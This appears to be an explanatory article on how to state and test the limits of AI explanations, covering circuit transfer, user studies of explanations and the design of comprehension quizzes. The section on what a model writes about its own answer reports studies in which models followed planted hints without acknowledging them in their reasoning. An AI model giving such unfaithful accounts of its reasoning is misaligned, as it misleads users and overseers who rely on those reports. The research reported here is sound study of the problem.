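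*automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the limits of its explanations. It gives the model and the type of prompt (short and factual), and disclaims immediate generalisation to larger models, long written reasoning or adversarial prompts. A reader can check a new case against these details, which would be impossible if the post said only that "results may not generalise".

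### From one prompt to a whole task

Researchers can test whether a mechanism extends to similar prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a task. Their method averages results over hundreds of prompts, unlike an attribution graph, which describes just one. They measured how much of the model's behaviour a circuit C reproduces:

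$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer over a wrong one. G is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with the circuit switched off. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

Rai and colleagues made several versions of each of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, the difficulty or the subject. They found a circuit for each version and tried it on the others. A transfer failed if the circuit did worse on another version than that version's own circuit did, by more than random variation would explain. The table counts pairs of versions across three models.

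| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who received something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction of the 136 pairs separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Only 43 pairs transferred both ways, but most of the others transferred in one direction. Some failures were large. In one model, a circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on finding the eighth.

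The results for repeated sequences show that a mechanism can carry over well, but a presenter can't assume that it will just because two prompts look alike. Reporting a good average score isn't enough either. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the box task, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuits for the separate tasks failed on each other's prompts, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. The combined circuit contained parts of both, so its high scores hid two different mechanisms, much as a partial dependence plot can hide opposite ICE curves.

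Other evidence is more favourable to generalisation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs of how a model represents toxicity, sentiment or reasoning in 100 prompts. The graphs shared a core of features and differed outside it, although the overlap was smaller for reasoning than for the other two concepts. This doesn't contradict the transfer failures, because the experiment examined how a model represents a concept, not how it completes a task. Once someone has compared enough prompts to tell the shared core from the rest of a graph, a presenter could describe the core as general and the rest as specific to its prompt.

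### What a model writes about its own answer

Most people who use a language model see the text it writes, but never a feature label or an attribution graph. The model may explain its answer in a reasoning trace, written before the answer, or in a justification, written with the answer or afterwards. A reader may take this explanation as a record of how the model reached the answer, and then as a guide to how it will answer other questions. The explanation could be unfaithful, or the reader could over-generalise from it, and each problem needs its own test.

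To test faithfulness, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), an Anthropic study from 2025 found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint, in models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

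*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model can mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint played no part in the reasoning. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. On that view, a trace that omits the professor may be incomplete and still describe other steps correctly. The reader should be told about the omission either way, because the lack of a mention doesn't rule out an influence.

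A scope statement should also specify whether the text is the reasoning trace, a summary or a later justification, because the major companies usually show a summary instead of the full trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports an analysis in which 87.5% of reasoning traces contained keywords from the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of these mentions.

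Presenters can also over-generalise from these measurements. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier research that found faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A presenter who said "this model's reasoning is 25% faithful" would be applying a result about one kind of hint to everything the model writes.

The randomNum example shows how to separate the two problems. Suppose Gemma wrote, "I got the range wrong because the inputs were called max and min." Renaming the inputs nearly eliminated the mistake, so this explanation would faithfully describe a cause. If Gemma had instead said the mistake came from the length of the code, and shortening the code had made no difference, the explanation would have been unfaithful.

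Someone who read the faithful account might still conclude that Gemma misreads every function with inputs called "max" and "min". Renaming the inputs in this code can't establish that, and the only way to find out is to try other code. The presenter therefore has to edit the original prompt to check the stated cause, and use different prompts to find out how far it applies. After doing only the first, a presenter could write:

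> The model wrote this explanation after its answer. When we renamed the inputs to check it, the number of responses with the mistake fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. We tested only this piece of code, so we don't know how often such names mislead the model elsewhere.

Another investigation by Karvonen and colleagues did test other prompts. A model had replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to the programming language MATLAB. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts they tested but never with R or JavaScript. Reporting both results helps readers see the limits of the finding.

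A full investigation runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2, so a company is unlikely to run one for every chat reply. It could run one for a mistake that many users encounter, or before publishing a claim about why the model behaves a certain way. For other explanations, the company can at least state that nobody has checked them.

A model's explanations can help readers predict its answers, so it would be a mistake to tell readers to ignore them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and other language models to predict a model's answers to altered questions. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Both groups predicted more accurately when they had the model's explanation. The gain averaged about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a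 stronger one. Reasoning written before the answer helped no more than a justification written afterwards.

These gains depended on how the researchers had altered the question. An explanation of the cheetah answer might help people guess the model's answer to a question about sports cars but not to one about birds. Hong and Roth measured whether people guessed correctly, not whether they noticed when the explanation gave them no basis for a guess.

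### Sources, counterarguments and warnings

In several experiments, researchers have added something to a language model's explanation to make readers more careful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong. Each person saw answers, half of them wrong, from an imaginary model called Theta. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

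| What people saw | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, although people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Across both cases, people given only sources answered an average of 52.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.7% for people given only explanations. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

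Theta's explanations gave reasons why an answer was true, such as the populations of Brazil and South America. Kim and colleagues note that such reasons don't necessarily reflect how a model arrived at its answer. Confirming the population of Brazil in a source doesn't show that the model used that figure.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested opposing arguments. They showed five groups of about 25 high-school graduates a model's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers and judged whether each was right.

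| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. This is promising, but they differed from the answer-only group by only about seven answers in a hundred, roughly one standard error, which could easily be chance. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, so Palod and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments increased it.

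*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* comes closer to testing a written warning.

In a 2025 experiment, participants had an important piece of information, a measure of personality fit, and were told that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Reasoning therefore made people more likely to agree even though they knew about the gap. But the warning was about what the AI knew, not about what its reasoning could show. These three groups also all received the warning, so comparing them can't show whether it helped.

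Tone can also affect how closely people check an explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) put omissions, contradictions and invented details into a model's reasoning about moral situations and showed it to 800 people. A confident tone made people scrutinise the reasoning less but hardly changed their agreement or stated trust, so a company that measured only trust would have missed the effect. More tentative wording might encourage people to look for errors, but finding an error is different from knowing which questions sound reasoning leaves open.

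These four experiments measured agreement, accuracy, trust or the detection of errors. None measured whether people understood the limits of an explanation. Someone could check a source, correctly reject the answer, and still believe that the explanation described how the model reached that answer.

Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The answers and traces came from DeepSeek R1, while a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. So R1 didn't write the explanations that people found most helpful for understanding it. A label such as "Another model wrote this argument after the answer" would give readers the fact they need to avoid mistaking the argument for R1's own explanation, though Palod and colleagues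 didn't test one.

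## Testing whether readers recognise the limits

To find out whether a caption on A's chart works, a lender has to ask applicants what they conclude from the chart, not whether they like the caption. Some of the questions have to be ones the chart doesn't give enough information to answer. Xuan and colleagues developed a test of this kind for their health experiment and later adapted it for the credit trial.

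### Choosing and sorting the questions

The tester starts by listing what readers want to know, preferably from interviews or from questions real applicants have sent in. For the credit trial, Xuan and colleagues used the four questions about an individual score and added one about whether a finding held for all applicants.

Next, the tester sorts the conclusions by scope, meaning whether the explanation supports them. This isn't always obvious, but a question is out of scope if two models would produce the same explanation and give different answers to it.

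A hypothetical second lender gives 100 points to applicants with a steady job and no high debt, and 40 to everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, its average is 55, the same as the first lender's. A scores 40 at both lenders, with attributions of −7.5 each for debt and the job. Clearing the debt would add 20 points at the first lender but nothing at the second. A can't tell from the chart which lender produced it, so even "Would clearing the debt raise A's score?" is out of scope.

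| Question about A's attribution chart | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which accounts for more of the gap between A's score and the average, debt or the job? | Neither, they are equal |
| Did A's debt contribute positively or negatively to the score? | Negatively |
| Would clearing the debt raise A's score? | Cannot tell |
| Would clearing the debt raise other applicants' scores? | Cannot tell |
| Would clearing the debt make A more likely to repay? | Cannot tell |

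When sorting questions into in scope and out of scope, the tester has to consider everything on the page, including the scope statement. If a caption reads "Clearing your debt would add 20 points", the third question is in scope for readers who see the caption and out of scope for those who don't. To compare the two groups, the tester needs questions with the same correct answer for both.

Readers shouldn't be able to guess from a question's wording whether the explanation can answer it. The credit trial was well designed for this, because a question about which factors had the biggest impact was in scope for feature attributions but out of scope for ICE curves. In the health experiment, each person saw either a true or a false version of every statement that the explanation settled, and both versions were about equally hard. Xuan and colleagues also piloted the health quiz with 12 researchers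 and 15 crowd workers, which helped them remove confusing wording.

### Running the test

1. Show readers the explanation for one or two practice cases, with the help that the tester wants to evaluate.
2. Remove the help.
3. Show the same kind of explanation for new cases and ask both kinds of question in random order.
4. Offer "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer to every question.

Testing readers on new cases, with the help removed, prevents them from repeating a memorised answer or looking one up. The explanation itself should stay on the screen. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of explanations for recommendations, removed the explanation before asking about it, so its scores reflect memory as well as comprehension.

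Applicants will normally have a printed scope statement in front of them. Testing them with the statement visible shows whether they read and apply it, and testing them on a new chart without it shows whether they remember the limit. A lender that prints the statement on every letter mainly needs the first test, but anyone whose statement may get separated from the chart needs both.

The order of the questions matters too. *Learning from How Users Interpret* asked people whether they would accept the recommendation before testing their comprehension, so that the test wouldn't draw their attention to particular details. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), people rated their own understanding lower after six comprehension tasks, so a tester who compares self-ratings between groups should collect them at the same point for everyone.

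### Why a single score misleads

The quiz in the credit trial had four within-scope questions and six out-of-scope ones. Three imaginary readers show what a single score can hide.

| Reader | Within scope | Out of scope | Overall score | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cannot tell" | 0% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Reads the chart perfectly but never answers "cannot tell" | 100% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
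| Gets half of each kind right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The person who learned nothing from the chart gets a higher overall score than the one who read it perfectly. Averaging the two accuracies removes that advantage but gives all three readers the same score, so the tester has to report both accuracies.

Testing only out-of-scope questions would be worse still, because a warning that made people doubt everything would look like a success. Misinformation research has had this problem. *Bad News* is an online game that teaches players to recognise the tricks behind fake news, and early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of the earlier data, which found that in all but two cases the game had made players more sceptical of all headlines without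 making them better at telling true ones from false ones.

### Separating caution from understanding

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure the two separately. Treat "cannot tell" as an alarm that readers should raise only for out-of-scope questions. The hit rate H is how often they answer "cannot tell" when it is correct, and the false-alarm rate F is how often they do so when the explanation contains the answer. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

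$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well readers distinguish the two kinds of question, and zero means they can't. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to answer "cannot tell".

Suppose a lender tests two captions, one that reads "Interpret with caution" and one that names a specific misreading. To calculate the overall scores below, we assume that readers answer a within-scope question correctly unless they choose "cannot tell".

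| Caption | Hits | False alarms | Overall score on ten questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 54% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| "Interpret with caution" | 60% | 31% | 64% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Specific misreading | 60% | 10% | 72% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Both captions double the hit rate, but the vague one also triples the false alarms, and d′ hardly changes. The vague caption makes readers more willing to say "cannot tell" without making them better at knowing when to say it, yet their overall score still rises by ten points.

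The calculation for the chatbot trial in an earlier section assumed that cautious readers switch answers to "cannot tell" at random. Signal detection theory assumes that they switch the answers they are least sure of first. Under that assumption, the test is harder for a scope statement to pass, because caution alone can raise hits faster than false alarms.

The published figures for the health experiment allow a rough estimate of d′. People chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.875 times across eight statements. Based on the recognition rates, about 1.1 of those choices were correct, and nearly 0.8 were for the four statements that the explanations settled. People therefore answered "cannot infer" for about 28% of the open statements and 19% of the settled ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. This estimate pools four kinds of explanation, but it suggests that even many of the correct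 "cannot infer" answers may have come from general uncertainty.

The formulas don't work for rates of 0% or 100%, which are common when someone answers only ten questions. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of questions. With six out-of-scope questions and four within-scope ones, a reader who always answers "cannot tell" then gets a d′ of 0.18 instead of 0. Equal numbers of each kind would avoid this, and more questions would reduce the correction's effect.

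The false-alarm rate can't replace accuracy on the within-scope questions, because a reader who confidently misreads the chart raises no false alarm but still gets the answer wrong.

### What "cannot tell" means to a reader

"Cannot tell from this explanation" is a claim about the explanation, so it would help to add "I'm not sure" as a separate answer for readers who don't know. Without it, unsure readers may choose "Cannot tell", and the tester will count their uncertainty as understanding. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* excluded "not sure" answers from its hit and false-alarm rates and reported them separately.

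People also differ in how readily they admit uncertainty. *The don't know option in progress testing* found that, among people with the same length of training, differences in knowledge explained 27% of the variation in exam scores, and the tendency to choose "don't know" explained another 8%. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* warns that the option can hide partial knowledge, as when someone can rule out one answer but can't choose between the rest.

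*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* recommends leaving out "I don't know" as an option when asking patients to guess which treatment they received. It notes that patients may choose that answer because they sense the researchers want it. In one trial 60% of patients said "I don't know", and in another 99% did, although the paper considers the patients in both trials equally unaware of their treatment.

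That advice doesn't suit a test of scope, where "cannot tell" is sometimes the correct answer. Removing that option would force readers to go beyond the explanation. But the concern about wording is a good reason to give every group the same instructions. If only the people with a scope statement learn that some questions have no answer, they may do better for that reason alone.

### What other measures detect and miss

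| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a second person's score | Generalising from one person to another | False rules that happen to give the right prediction |
| Willingness to change an input | Misreadings that would lead to a bad decision | The reason for the decision |
| Confidence, split by correctness | Readers who are sure of an unsupported conclusion | Errors that readers make hesitantly |
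| Reliance on the model's output | Accepting wrong outputs or rejecting correct ones | False beliefs about how the model reached a correct output |
| Satisfaction | Explanations that people dislike | Whether their conclusions are justified |

In the interviews about Alex's credit score, Xuan and colleagues asked people to predict a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone. The tester should choose a second applicant for whom the likely false rule and the model disagree, and let people answer that they can't tell. For example, someone who concludes from A's refusal that this lender refuses everyone with high debt will wrongly predict a refusal for B, but will correctly predict a loan for C, who has no high debt, so testing with C would miss the mistake.

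Willingness to act is closer to what a lender cares about. Tešić and Hahn used it to show that counterfactuals affected career advice. But a person may refuse to act on a factor because changing it is expensive, or recommend it for a good reason unrelated to the explanation. The list of factors should include some that would help and some that wouldn't, so that the tester can count good advice lost as well as bad advice prevented.

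People may report low confidence just because they chose "cannot tell", so the tester could instead ask, "How sure are you that the chart doesn't show this?"

Measuring reliance doesn't test whether readers recognise an explanation's limits. A might see the counterfactual about debt, clear the debt and get the loan, while still believing that debt was the only reason for the refusal. Knowledge of the subject also affects reliance. When Palod and colleagues divided participants by how familiar they were with a problem, a summary of the model's reasoning worked very well for people who could already solve it, but was the least helpful explanation for people with only some familiarity. These subgroups were small, so the pattern may not replicate, but someone who can check an answer independently can reject a wrong answer without understanding the explanation's limits.

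### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, found that the studies measured user experience more often than any other aspect of explainability. Of the articles in that category, 82% measured satisfaction and usefulness.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people find useful explanations more satisfying than empty ones. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the correct age. A third also read a useful explanation, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another third read an empty one, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest got no explanation. All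 three groups then did ten new cases without help.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

People with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people with empty ones (p = 0.0025), but both groups were about equally satisfied with the program that gave the explanations. The evidence for equal satisfaction was barely significant (p = 0.048), and "equal" allowed for a difference of up to half a point on a seven-point scale. The test also measured whether people had learned to choose a filing age, not whether they understood the limits of an explanation. Still, a company that asked only about satisfaction could easily have kept the empty explanations.

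Satisfaction ratings may even be a misleading measure of a scope statement. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a common questionnaire whose eight items include whether the explanations "appear complete to me" and "contain sufficient details". A scope statement that works makes readers notice that the explanation is incomplete, so it could lower both ratings. Disclosing the limits did lower the rating for detail in the credit trial with feature attributions.

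Newer questionnaires record people's perceptions and don't test whether they recognise an explanation's limits. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) measures how well people think they understand the inputs that an explanation mentions, and *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a scale for how predictable a system seems to them. The most relevant guidance comes from Xuan and colleagues (2026), who recommend that evaluations include deliberately out-of-scope questions for which "cannot tell" is a valid answer. This gives testers a question format, but they still have to write the questions for each explanation.

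### How many readers to test

For the credit trial, Xuan and colleagues calculated that comparing three groups required about 53 people in each. This assumed a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size f = 0.25. With equal groups, f is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores within a group.

The required number of people grows roughly with 1/f², so halving the effect size roughly quadruples it. The figures in the last column assume that individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and that the three group averages are equally spaced.

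| Effect size f | People per group | Gap between the highest and lowest group averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53 | 18 points |
| 0.20 | 82 | 15 points |
| 0.15 | 144 | 11 points |
| 0.10 | 323 | 7 points |

A sentence beside a chart may have a smaller effect than a chatbot does. The effect in Tešić and Hahn's first experiment corresponds to an f of about 0.18. Detecting an effect of that size would require roughly 105 people per group, and they had about 30.

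These numbers are for detecting any difference among the three groups, but a lender usually wants to know whether one caption works better than another. If the 18-point gap in the first row splits evenly, neighbouring groups are 9 points apart, and the lender needs about 168 people in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A lender with fewer volunteers can still use the test to find common misreadings, but it shouldn't treat a non-significant difference as evidence that a caption makes no difference.

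### Controls for time, practice and wording

If one group gets a scope statement and another gets nothing, the first group also has more to read and a hint that something needs care. A fairer comparison uses three groups:

- **No note:** the chart alone.
- **Neutral note:** "We calculated these figures with our scoring system when we received your application."
- **Scope statement:** "The figure for debt doesn't show how many points you would gain by clearing it."

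The neutral note serves the same purpose as Shymanski and colleagues' empty explanations. If everyone has the same instructions, practice cases and minimum time with the chart, a difference between the last two groups comes from what the note contains. To test a chatbot, the control group needs a chatbot too, perhaps one that only defines terms and answers within-scope questions.

The questions also need controls. In an earlier study, Iyengar and others found that 1,002 Indian participants got better at distinguishing true headlines from fake ones after playing the game *Bad News*. But everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same different set afterwards, so the improvement may have come from an easier second set. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 people and swapped the sets for about half of them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,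 people scored 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Each set had only two true headlines, which Seabrooke and colleagues consider a major limitation.

A test of explanations can go wrong in the same way if the practice applicants are harder to judge than the new ones. Swapping the two sets for half the readers fixes this. It is often simpler to skip the test before the help and compare randomly assigned groups, because a question like "Can you tell from this chart?" may itself teach people to look for limits.

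### Later tests and real decisions

Because applicants may act on a letter months after reading it, the tester could randomly assign some people to take the quiz immediately and others to take it several weeks later, with a new applicant's chart. Using separate groups avoids the extra practice people would get from taking the quiz twice. Some of the later group could also receive a reminder. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that the effects of *Bad News* were detectable for up to 13 weeks if players received regular reminders. Given Seabrooke and colleagues' criticism, the lasting effect may have been general scepticism, so a delayed test also needs within-scope questions.

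Eventually the lender should look at what applicants do. It could send refused applicants either the old letter or the new one at random, ask what they plan to change, and run the model to check whether that change would lead to approval. If more people who get the new letter choose a change that works, the new letter is better for them, whatever they say about it. Later applications are weaker evidence, because many people who understand the letter still can't clear a debt or find a steady job. The lender would still need the quiz to find out why a letter failed. An applicant who does nothing may have misread "debt: −7.5" as the most they could gain, or may not have the money.
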